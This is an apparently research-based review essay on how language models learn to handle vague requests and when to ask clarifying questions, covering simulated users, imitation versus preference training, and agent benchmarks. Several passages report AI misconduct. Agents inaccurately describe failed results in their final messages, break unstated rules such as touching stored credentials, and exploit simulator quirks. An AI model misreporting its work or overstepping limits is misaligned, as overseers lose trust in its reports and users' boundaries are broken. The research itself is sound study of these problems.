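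To turn this into a reward, the researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs and hid between one and 15 details from each. The model saw a short request based on what was left, asked a simulated user one question for each hidden detail, and then wrote a full description. Its reward was the share of hidden details that the description included. Training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2% for Qwen3 8B. When the model could not ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. The study compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so it doesn't show whether imitation could have achieved the same.

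During training, the model never had to decide when to stop asking questions. When it could choose, it tended to ask too few and recovered 7 to 13 points less. Training with impatient simulated users, who might stop answering at any time, did not make it better at dealing with them.

### How far simulated users resemble real ones

All these methods rely on language models that play the user, and these models are easier to work with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who carried out customer-service tasks with an AI agent. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information early and seldom showed real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, the simulators quietly tried something else instead of objecting. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulators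 than with people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76 out of 100, while people compared with one another scored 93.

Simulated users can also differ from real ones in how they react to disagreement. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) finds that real users object more when an assistant challenges a view they have stated. The study's main GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less and tended to repeat its request, though two Claude simulators and another GPT model came closer to real users.

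These differences could teach a model that asking questions is more useful and less annoying than it is, because simulated users patiently answer every question in full. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted some sentences from simulated users' replies before the agent saw them. Every agent they tested did worse. With 40% of sentences missing, one agent's score fell by 12.7 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark. Standard reinforcement learning with these less informative users didn't reliably help.

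A prompt that made agents ask five times as often after a reply with missing sentences changed their success rate by less than two points either way. A single request at the right moment recovered far more. Standard training gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a helpful question earns no more than a pointless repeated search. When Bao and colleagues instead compared turns from different conversations that had reached a similar point, a small model's success on booking tasks rose from 72.0% to 76.8%. A longer horizon is thus more useful when training can credit the turns that made the difference.

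In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that the simulator matters. They trained copies of one assistant with the same reward and algorithm, and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a model instructed to act like a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. They asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side.

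People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the original in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. Yet its score with that simulator had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the original in 58.1% of comparisons. A larger simulator helped only if it was fine-tuned. The reward was based on the quality of the whole conversation, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from clarifying questions.

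A good score with the simulator used in training is weak evidence of success with people. In the STaR-GATE study, the win rate fell from 72% to between 62% and 65% when other models played the user. The results of *When and What to Ask* (2026) are open to the same doubt, because the same judge model plays the user and scores the replies in both training and testing.

Simulators can still be useful for comparing finished assistants. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of about 0.7 between human ratings and those of simulators that had a profile of the user's background and writing style. But simulators are riskier to use in training than in testing, because the model being trained can learn to exploit their quirks.

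Two of the methods did work with real people. In the CollabLLM study, 201 people wrote documents with one of three assistants. Those who worked with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model and took 10.4% less time. People took longest with the third assistant, whose prompt encouraged questions, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM was trained with a role-playing simulator, the kind that brought no benefit in the experiment by Suh and colleagues. The two studies used similar writing tasks but differed in model size and reward, so either difference could explain the different results. The human test also did not include a version trained on immediate rewards, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead.

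M R and colleagues tested their model with 76 people, who tried to recreate a photograph by describing it and answering the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, people answered 2.8 questions per picture on average, compared with 4.9 for the untrained one, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. The trained model's questions moved the final description about twice as far toward the photograph's reference description as the untrained model's did. But each of its questions was about 21 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, whereas someone with a vague request may not yet know what they want.

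## Whether the skill carries over to unseen tasks

People will always send an assistant requests that its developers did not anticipate, so skill with vague requests is of limited use unless it extends beyond the training examples. Researchers use "generalisation" for three abilities that are easy to confuse. The first is handling a new task, as when a model trained to summarise and translate can also correct grammar. The second is handling a new wording of a familiar task, as when a model trained on "Summarise this article" also understands "Boil this down for me". The third is handling a request that leaves open what the user wants, as when a model trained on requests for three-sentence summaries responds sensibly to "Do something with this report for Monday". A model that can follow complete instructions for many new tasks may still fail to notice when an instruction is incomplete.

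### Held-out tasks

Early research on instruction tuning concentrated on how models handled new tasks. The FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions papers grouped their tasks by type, left whole groups out of training and tested on those. Leaving out one dataset at a time would have been too easy a test, because a model trained to classify film reviews has already learned most of what it needs to classify restaurant reviews.

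According to Ouyang and colleagues, studies consistently find that tuning a model on a range of tasks with instructions improves its performance on held-out tasks, with or without worked examples in the prompt. Imitation can therefore improve a model's performance on tasks it has not practised.

It is less clear how much of this ability comes from learning to read instructions. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained models on example answers without the accompanying instructions. The models could still respond to a wide range of requests. Human evaluators accepted 90% of the answers from versions of Gemma 2 9B trained this way. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 and corrected for length, these answers won 40% of the time against those of normally tuned versions.

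Pairing instructions with answers in training helped most with detailed requirements. Llama 3.1 8B met 77% of the individual requirements in a set of complex prompts after normal tuning and 69% after training on answers alone. In one example, a prompt asked for physics questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, but the answer-only model put the brackets first.

An and colleagues conclude that models learn to process instructions during their initial training on web text, which contains many questions followed by answers. If so, good performance on an unfamiliar request is weak evidence for any particular tuning method. When the researchers trained models on answers alone and included refusals that explained a safety policy, the models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on requests paired with answers. A model might similarly learn when to ask clarifying questions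 from seeing only the questions, without the requests that prompted them, but An and colleagues did not test this.

### Instructive Decoding

Instruction-tuned models still have trouble with unfamiliar tasks. In *Instructive Decoding*, Kim and colleagues worked with models that other researchers had tuned on 757 English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, with 100 examples of each. They tested the models on 119 other tasks in 12 categories, including title generation, grammar correction and word analogies.

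Their method changes how a finished model chooses its words and leaves its weights alone. At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token. It does this once with the real instruction, giving scores $z_t$, and once with a "noisy" instruction, giving scores $\tilde z_t$. The most effective noisy instruction began "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked." The next token is then

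$$y_t = \arg\max\ \mathrm{softmax}\big[z_t - \epsilon\,\tilde z_t\big],$$

where ε, usually 0.3, sets how much the noisy scores count.

Suppose a model must answer "True" or "False". With the real instruction, it gives "True" a score of 5.0 and "False" 4.8. With the noisy instruction, it gives them 6.0 and 4.0, because it tends to answer "True" whatever the instruction. Subtracting 0.3 times the noisy scores removes part of this bias and leaves 3.2 for "True" and 3.6 for "False", so the model now answers "False".

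The table gives average Rouge-L scores on the 119 tasks. Rouge-L measures how much an answer's word sequence overlaps with that of a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model size | Normal decoding | Contrast with no instruction | Contrast with the misleading instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 41.1 | 41.8 | 42.2 |
| 3 billion | 45.4 | 46.4 | 46.7 |
| 11 billion | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.4 |

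With the misleading instruction as the contrast, the 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 11-billion-parameter model did without a contrast. Leaving the instruction out of the second calculation worked nearly as well, so most of the gain did not depend on misleading the model. This suggests that the models partly ignored instructions for unfamiliar tasks and wrote what they would have written from the input alone. The gain was much larger for Alpaca 7B, which had never trained on this collection and whose score rose from 23.6 to 31.4.

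Two worked examples in the prompt helped the 3-billion-parameter model far more than the contrast did, raising its score from 45.4 to 54.3. Adding the contrast to the examples raised the score by less than half a point. Rouge-L cannot establish whether the examples helped by explaining an unfamiliar task or by showing a preferred length and format that the instruction left out.

These tasks are unfamiliar but not vague, because each comes with a written definition of what to do. A clarifying question would also score close to zero, even if a careful person would have asked it, because it shares almost no words with the reference answer. The results therefore do not support the untested claim about vague queries in the same paper's appendix.

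### InstructGPT outside its training data

The first evidence that RLHF carries over to new tasks was a few examples from InstructGPT. More than 96% of its training data was in English, and little of it involved code, but the model could write a story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece and explain what a list does in a short program. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general notion of following instructions.

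The researchers also write, "We do not track these behaviors quantitatively." They picked the prompts by hand but did not select among the outputs. The model often replied in English to instructions in other languages, and its explanation of the code was not quite right. They compared the model with untuned GPT-3 but not with the version trained only on demonstrations, so the examples cannot show which training stage produced the ability. Both prompts were clear, so the examples also do not test how the model handles vague requests.

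Ouyang and colleagues measured whether their results extended to new raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of new raters with 69.6%. A separate team of raters, who had produced no training data, also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. The reward models had evidently learned more than particular raters' tastes. But the new raters came from the same contracting companies and had no better way of knowing what a customer meant by a vague request.

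The final evaluation used requests from customers whose data had not appeared in training, so the requests were new, but the kinds of task may not have been. A theoretical result by Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) has the same restriction. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, they prove a bound on generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where *n* is the number of training samples, so four times as much data halves the bound. The proof assumes a simple linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features. A kind of vagueness that never occurs in training could easily violate the assumption about coverage.

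### Instruction tuning and RLHF under distribution shift

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested models based on LLaMA 7B after instruction tuning and again after RLHF, on data similar to the training data and on data that differed from it. The InstructGPT examples lack this comparison. The researchers trained their reward models on human preferences, but used GPT-4 to judge the final outputs against reference answers.

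The models trained on summarising Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. The RLHF model wrote better summaries of both the posts and the articles. However, the quality of both models' summaries fell by about the same amount from posts to news, so RLHF's lead came from summarising better overall rather than from generalising better.

Kirk and colleagues tested instruction following on two unfamiliar test sets. AlpacaEval collects requests from several public sources. The instruction-tuned and RLHF models' scores fell about equally on this set, although RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons rose by about 3.5 points. The other set, Sequential Instructions, packs several steps into one request, and each step often builds on the one before. The instruction-tuned model's score fell much more than the RLHF model's on this set. The researchers suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow as requests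 differ more from the training data, which would help explain its success with real users.

That is the best evidence in these studies that preference training carries over to new tasks. But sequential instructions are difficult because they specify a lot, and a model that has become better at completing every step might be no better at noticing what a vague request leaves out. The comparison also doesn't fully separate imitation from human preferences, since the demonstrations for instruction following came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

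Kirk and colleagues included a third method, best-of-16, to separate the reward model's contribution from that of reinforcement learning. The instruction-tuned model writes 16 answers, and the reward model picks one. This did better than instruction tuning alone on both summarisation and instruction following. Compared with RLHF, it did better on summarisation but worse on instruction following. Human judgements can therefore improve answers to unfamiliar requests even without reinforcement learning, although generating 16 answers each time takes a lot of computation.

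RLHF also made the outputs less varied. The researchers drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and compared them by word sequences, by meaning and by how often they contradicted one another. Variety fell substantially on the first two measures but not on the third. A stronger drift penalty reduced both quality and variety. The researchers measured this loss only on summarisation, because their early tests on instruction following found no meaningful difference. The loss fits the narrowing in the football example, but a summary of one post does not have two readings, so the result doesn't show whether RLHF makes a model drop one reading of a vague request.

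### Changed rules and changed wordings

A later comparison uses reinforcement learning without human preferences. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on a card game and a navigation task. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, means training on demonstrations.) In the card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 at test time. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left".

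An automatic checker supplied the reward in both tasks. The table shows the percentage of successes under the new rules. The navigation figures are for individual steps.

| Task | Starting model | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
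| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Further imitation nearly destroyed the model's ability to navigate under the new rules, while reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation improved it. But the reinforcement learning started from a model already trained by imitation. When the researchers skipped that stage in the card game, every run failed because the untuned model wrote long, rambling replies that the checker could not use. Reinforcement learning also could not restore the performance of a model that had trained on imitation for too long. Much of the gain in the card game depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. The gain was about half a percentage point with one attempt and six points with ten.

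The prompts stated the new rules in full, so the experiment tests whether a model follows its instructions, not whether it can handle incomplete ones. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* attributes the failure of imitation to models not following their instructions. The researchers trained models on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The training prompts always used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompts renamed these commands 1, 2, 3 and 4, success fell to zero.

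A false version of the test gave the new names in the prompt, but the game accepted only the old ones. The Qwen model solved 93% of these puzzles. It had learned to solve Sokoban but had stopped using the part of the prompt that never changed in training. Replacing the command names with random words in each training example removed most of the problem. The next table gives the Qwen model's success rates on Sokoban, in per cent.

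| Training | Original commands | Numbers | Letters | Mixed symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, fixed commands | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Imitation, varied commands | 91 | 89 | 92 | 84 | 9 |
| Imitation, varied commands and written reasoning | 100 | 98 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 76 | 55 | 10 |

Varied commands fixed the model's trouble with new wordings, but its performance on harder puzzles improved only when the demonstrations included reasoning. A model can therefore generalise well in one respect and badly in another, even within one small game.

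The result is weaker evidence for imitation than it appears in the table. The written reasoning came from a model that the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning on each task, so the models trained to imitate it were copying behavior learned through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning baseline may also have been weak, since the Llama version solved only 43% of the original puzzles.

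*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* compares reinforcement learning with imitation trained on different amounts of data. In the usual comparison, reinforcement learning generates eight answers to each question, while imitation gets one correct answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 sets of other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation did less well with one answer per question, came close with about 39,000 correct answers, and matched reinforcement learning with about 138,000 answers, most of them wrong. The wrong answers may have helped because they still contained some correct steps.

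Imitation came out ahead when 90% of the examples were from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% were from a larger model. The study is good evidence that imitation can pass on skills that generalise. It is weaker evidence that developers could have obtained those skills without reinforcement learning, since the best examples again depended largely on it.

Whether a skill carries over also depends on how long the model is trained. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3 14B to imitate long solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, the model had hardly improved on some other kinds of task and had become worse at others. After eight passes, its accuracy had risen from 44% to 63% on graduate-level science questions and from 38% to 55% on coding problems. A researcher who stopped early would have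 concluded that imitation does not generalise. However, training on a different set of mathematics solutions, of poor quality, did lasting damage and lowered coding accuracy to 20%.

Ren and colleagues also report results on open-ended requests, which are closer to vague ones. A reward model gave the trained model's answers an average score of 1.42, up from 0.53 before training. But when the researchers trained on only the final solutions from the same demonstrations, without the long reasoning, the score was 2.11. Including the reasoning therefore lowered the score on these requests, although it had helped a lot with science and code. It also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

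*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about vision-language models and proposes to close the gap by filtering the training examples. Together, the replies make it hard to maintain that imitation merely memorises, but they provide much less evidence about human feedback. The card game, Sokoban and mathematics experiments used reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which require tasks with a definite right answer. Such tasks leave no doubt about what the user wants, so these experiments could not have included vague requests.

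The Sokoban failure resembles what Song and colleagues found with missing information. Their models refused unanswerable problems less often after training only on complete problems, much as the Qwen model stopped reading command names that never changed.

### From clear requests to vague ones

A few experiments have tested whether models can handle unfamiliar vague requests, usually after training on other vague ones. The AmbiBench experiment is the best controlled. What its model learned by imitation carried over to two held-out labelling tasks, but the experiment's tasks were very similar. After training on coding conversations, CollabLLM asked more questions about ambiguous texts, but it also asked more about clear ones.

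*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* describes a model that avoided this side effect. The researchers trained it on questions about financial tables, rewarding it for clarifying questions that bring in useful information, and then tested it on two sets of general knowledge questions. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of questions from TriviaQA and 9.4% from NQ Open, far less often than on ambiguous questions about financial tables. It asked about words with two meanings or unclear time periods rather than vaguely requesting more context. When it had to answer directly, it was about as accurate as the model it started from.

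The researchers interpret these low rates as sensible restraint, but the model may also have missed many ambiguities. AmbigQA takes its questions from NQ Open, and about 60% of the AmbigQA questions in Zhang, Knox and Choi's experiment counted as ambiguous. Some of those ambiguities are too minor to justify a clarifying question, but a rate of 9.4% doesn't show that the model found the important ones.

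The writing experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closest to comparing the two methods on unfamiliar vague requests. Reinforcement learning with an automatic reward beat imitation, and they conclude that imitation does not reliably teach a model to ask useful questions in unseen situations. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the imitating model learned from another model's conversations, while the reinforcement learning model learned from its own attempts.

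Most other work covers only one field. *Let Me Clarify* notes that research on clarifying questions has concentrated on information-seeking conversations. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model for software tasks that matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Its designers expect their training method to work in other fields but leave those to future work. Even if the method does work there, retraining a model for each new field would not show that the skill carries over.

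### A test that would compare the methods

None of these studies trains two copies of the same base model on the same requests, one by imitation and the other with human preferences, then tests both on kinds of vague requests that were absent from training. Such a test would be feasible but expensive.

The researchers would start with an untuned model, tune it on demonstrations for a mixture of clear and vague requests, and make two copies. One copy would get preference training on human comparisons of answers to those requests. The other would get extra demonstrations for the same requests, written with as much paid labour as the comparisons took. Without the extra demonstrations, any advantage for preference training might just reflect more human work, as it might in the InstructGPT comparison.

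The training set would leave out whole kinds of vagueness, much as FLAN left out whole kinds of task. For example, it might include travel and shopping requests that lack a budget or a date, but exclude data analysis requests that lack a goal. Participants would write down what they wanted before typing a short request, answer any questions the model asked, and judge the final result against their notes. Each request would have a complete version and a reworded one, so that the researchers could tell whether a failure came from the vagueness, the subject or the wording.

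As in the original claim, the gain from preference training would have to be larger on vague requests than on clear ones, but here the requests must be of kinds absent from training. The gain is now the success rate of the copy trained on preferences minus that of the copy trained on extra demonstrations, so comparing the gains on vague and clear requests involves four success rates. If the researchers measure each rate on *n* separate requests, the standard error of the difference between the two gains is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$. To detect a difference of five percentage points at two standard errors, they would need up to 1,600 requests per rate. Giving both copies the same requests would probably reduce that number. In InstructGPT's test set, 7.9% of requests had unclear intent, so finding 1,600 unclear ones in a similar sample would take about 20,000 requests. The researchers would do better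 to collect vague requests on purpose.

If preference training helped with the kinds of vagueness in the training set but not with new ones, the model would have learned particular patterns rather than a general skill. If the two copies did equally well on everything, the examples would matter more than the training method. The researchers should also run the preference training twice, once with raters who judge only the first reply and once with raters who see how the conversation ends. Otherwise, a poor result could come from how they collected the judgements rather than from using human preferences.

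## When current assistants guess and when they ask

People with different views on training also disagree about what counts as handling a vague request well. Those who blame preference training for guessing treat it as a failure when an assistant doesn't ask a clarifying question. But a rater who preferred the guess may have been right, so we can learn little from how often an assistant asks without some idea of how often it should.

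### When a question is worth asking

Let *p* be the chance that the model's best guess is wrong, and *L* the loss to the user if it is. A question costs *c* and has a chance *s* of revealing what the user meant. If it fails, the model falls back on its guess. Asking then pays when

$$s \cdot p \cdot L > c.$$

Suppose again that 30% of the people who ask about Louisville's basketball championships mean the women's team. Someone who wanted the women's total but got the men's can type "women's" and have the right answer in 15 seconds. A clarifying question takes ten seconds to read and answer. Even if it always works, it saves only 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 seconds on average, so the model should guess and state which team it means, or give both totals. The loss stays this small only if the user notices the mistake. If the wrong total ends up in a printed programme and takes ten minutes to correct, asking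 saves three minutes on average, far more than the ten seconds it takes.

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to speed up a monthly report, a job that will take an hour. The agent could store old results or rewrite the database query, and there is a 30% chance that it picks the approach she doesn't want. A wrong choice wastes the hour, plus 15 minutes of her time to review the work and explain the problem. Counting her time and the agent's equally, the expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × 75 = 22.5 minutes. Asking her takes one minute, and would still save time on average if the risk of a wrong guess were only 2%.

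If she has left for a meeting, an agent that stops and waits 40 minutes for her reply loses more time than her answer is likely to save. It would do better to ask before she leaves, or to work on the parts that don't depend on her answer.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that estimates both sides of this comparison. A language model lists several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates how a user with each intention would answer a possible question, and scores what the assistant would do next. Let *b* be the assistant's current belief about what the user wants, *b*′ its belief after an answer and *b*″ its belief after a correction. *R* is the expected reward for acting on a belief. The assistant asks when

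$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(b')\big] - c_{\text{question}} - c_{\text{answer}} > V(b), \qquad V(b) = R(b) + \mathbb{E}\big[R(b'') - c_{\text{correction}}\big].$$

The last term gives the assistant credit for what it learns when the user corrects it. It is zero if the assistant's action ends the conversation.

On household tasks with simulated users, this method reached a preference satisfaction rate of 56–59%, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to clarify, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked. In a question-answering test where users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often determined that asking first had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well, and they asked for clarification less often at higher reasoning effort.

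Asking until the model is certain would be a poor substitute for this calculation, because an answer can resolve uncertainty without changing the result. *Asking What Matters* also reports that, on software tasks, irrelevant or unusable replies cancel out the information gained from extra questions.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI has changed its wording on clarifying questions. The first Model Spec, from 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. It also included an instruction to support the different needs of chat and programmatic use, and a clarifying question is of little use to a program that expects a finished answer. The 2025 version, as Mowshowitz lists it in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, has the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which leaves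 room for a model to guess and say what it assumed.

In the version dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI also told the assistant to work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask "as appropriate". This resembles the inequality above, because an action is sensitive in this sense when a wrong assumption would make its results worse. But the words "necessary" and "appropriate" leave the threshold for asking to the model's judgement, and therefore to its training.

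OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other evidence to infer what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This context can make a wrong guess less likely without the model having to ask the user a question. It can also mislead the model, for example when someone who usually wants short summaries needs a long one.

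Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Whether to ask is often a hard case, because the likelihood of a mistake, the harm it would do and the burden of a question can favour different choices. The new text may also take time to affect behaviour. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the update and that it is exploring new training methods.

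Anthropic relies more openly on judgement. It writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". It wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out any suitable rule itself. In its summary, Anthropic says that Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". That is a reason to let users choose between readings that matter to them, but also not to pester them about details they evidently left to the model.

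### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic has published figures on its coding agent, Claude Code, from interactive sessions (500,000, according to the copy at MarketNews). On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic JS. Both rates were lower on simpler goals. An agent that asks more on harder tasks follows the inequality at least roughly, since mistakes there are probably more likely and more serious.

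Only some of these questions concerned vague requests. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports Anthropic's finding that 35% of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and 13% to clarify a vague request. If the same shares hold for the most complex goals, Claude asked about a vague request in roughly 2% of turns. This is probably an undercount, because offering a choice of approaches can also fill a gap in a request.

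People interrupted to supply missing technical context in 32% of cases, or about 2% of turns on the most complex goals. Claude might have avoided some of those interruptions by asking earlier.

Such logs record questions and interruptions but not wrong guesses that nobody noticed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in The Greek Courier's copy, reports that human interventions among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better guesses could explain both changes. But people also check less as they gain experience. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%, according to a summary by the investment association CFA UK. Experienced users also interrupt more often, so they haven't stopped watching.

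### Agents with incomplete instructions

Tests can reveal silent mistakes because the researchers know what the user was supposed to want. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete. In the others, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or a constraint (such as which files are off limits) was either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models from the DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 families in four harnesses (programs that supply a model with context and run its tools). They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

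An agent succeeded if it finished the intended task without breaking any of its constraints. Nobody answered the agents' questions during the runs. To estimate the effect of an answer, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average result on the complete version. The table gives percentages of runs.

| What the instructions left open | Finished the task | Succeeded | Estimated success with questions answered |
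|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

The gains in the last column allow a rough estimate of how often agents asked. If every run with a question failed, and an answer would have raised those runs to the average success rate of 76.5%, then agents asked in about 32% of runs with a missing goal but only 4% of those with a missing constraint. They mostly asked when they couldn't proceed. When a constraint was missing, they finished as many tasks as with complete instructions but broke a rule every time.

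The zero in the last row is partly due to the design. The agents could pass only by respecting a rule that the request no longer mentioned, so they had little basis for estimating the risk of breaking it. Still, some of the rules protected things like stored credentials, which a careful assistant might hesitate to open without permission.

### Newer models and simulated people

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks in a web browser. About half were information tasks, such as comparing products, and half were actions, such as sending an email or booking a stay. A language model playing one of 44 invented people rewrote each instruction as that person might put it, which often meant leaving out requirements. The model being tested could ask this simulated person up to five questions.

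On average, agents met 69% of a task's requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the rewritten ones. The next table shows the percentage of rewritten tasks on which each model asked at least one question, the number of questions it asked across the whole experiment, and the percentage of those questions that were about a requirement the person had left out.

| Model | Asked, information tasks | Asked, action tasks | Number of questions | About an omitted requirement |
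|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0 | 53.5 | 158 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8 | 49.3 | 122 | 27 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6 | 40.3 | 96 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0 | 31.2 | 65 | 42 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3 | 27.1 | 64 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6 | 22.9 | 55 | 36 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3 | 16.7 | 31 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 6.4 | 9 | 33 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 9 | 33 |

All nine models asked more often before taking actions than on information tasks. This makes sense, since some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. But in many cases the models were only asking for confirmation, as the person had told them to. Overall, they asked in 78% of action tasks when the person wanted to review the work first, and in 16% when the person told them to act.

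Asking more questions also did not guarantee more useful ones. GPT-6 Astra asked more than twice as many questions as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but by these percentages only about 24 of them concerned an omitted requirement, compared with 27 of DeepSeek's. Of all 609 questions, 53% were about something the person had already stated. If only 24% of questions had been useful in the example of the monthly report, the average saving would have dropped from 22.5 minutes to 5.4, which would still justify asking one question but not several.

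Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its average score on the rewritten tasks went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a change too small to rule out chance. In 59.9% of the runs that scored lower than with the original instruction, the agent had acted on what the person said and still got it wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely on requirements that the person never raised. These shares are approximate, because human annotators agreed only moderately with the judge model about what the person had raised.

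The simulated people also made questions less useful. 78% of their answers added details that the original task didn't contain, and 9% conflicted with it. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask about action tasks whose instructions were already complete, its success rate dropped from 58% to 47%, because it followed constraints the simulated people had invented. A real person who adds a constraint presumably means it, so the result is weaker evidence against asking than it appears.

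The loss also remained when the researchers showed GPT-6 Astra each person's profile, which is similar to the background that OpenAI now wants its models to consider. Scores fell by 2.7 points on information tasks and rose by 2.8 on actions, though the rise was within the margin of error. Older people got shorter answers that met fewer of their requirements. The profile indicated what kind of answer might suit the reader but didn't supply the details missing from the request.

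The case for guessing first depends on users noticing wrong guesses, but the simulated users often didn't. After the agent reported back, they believed that 56% of failed actions had succeeded, and they still believed this of 27% after seeing the state of the website. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 gave more accurate reports than most. Among runs that lost points, Astra's final message misdescribed the result in 12% of information tasks and 14% of actions, and Opus 5.5's did so in 24% of information tasks and 6% of actions.

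### Lucky guesses and well-sourced mistakes

A correct result doesn't always mean the agent understood the request. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use websites while receiving images from the user's point of view. On 28 ambiguous tasks, four models chose the right item in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those 78, at least two plausible items remained when the agent chose, and the user had given an answer that settled the matter in only three. A training reward that checked only the final item would encourage all 69 guesses. Those guesses were also reasonable if the agent could easily swap the item. But up to 30% of guesses may have been wrong, and at that rate, asking a question that reliably identifies the right item is better whenever a mistake is more than about three times as bad as having to ask.

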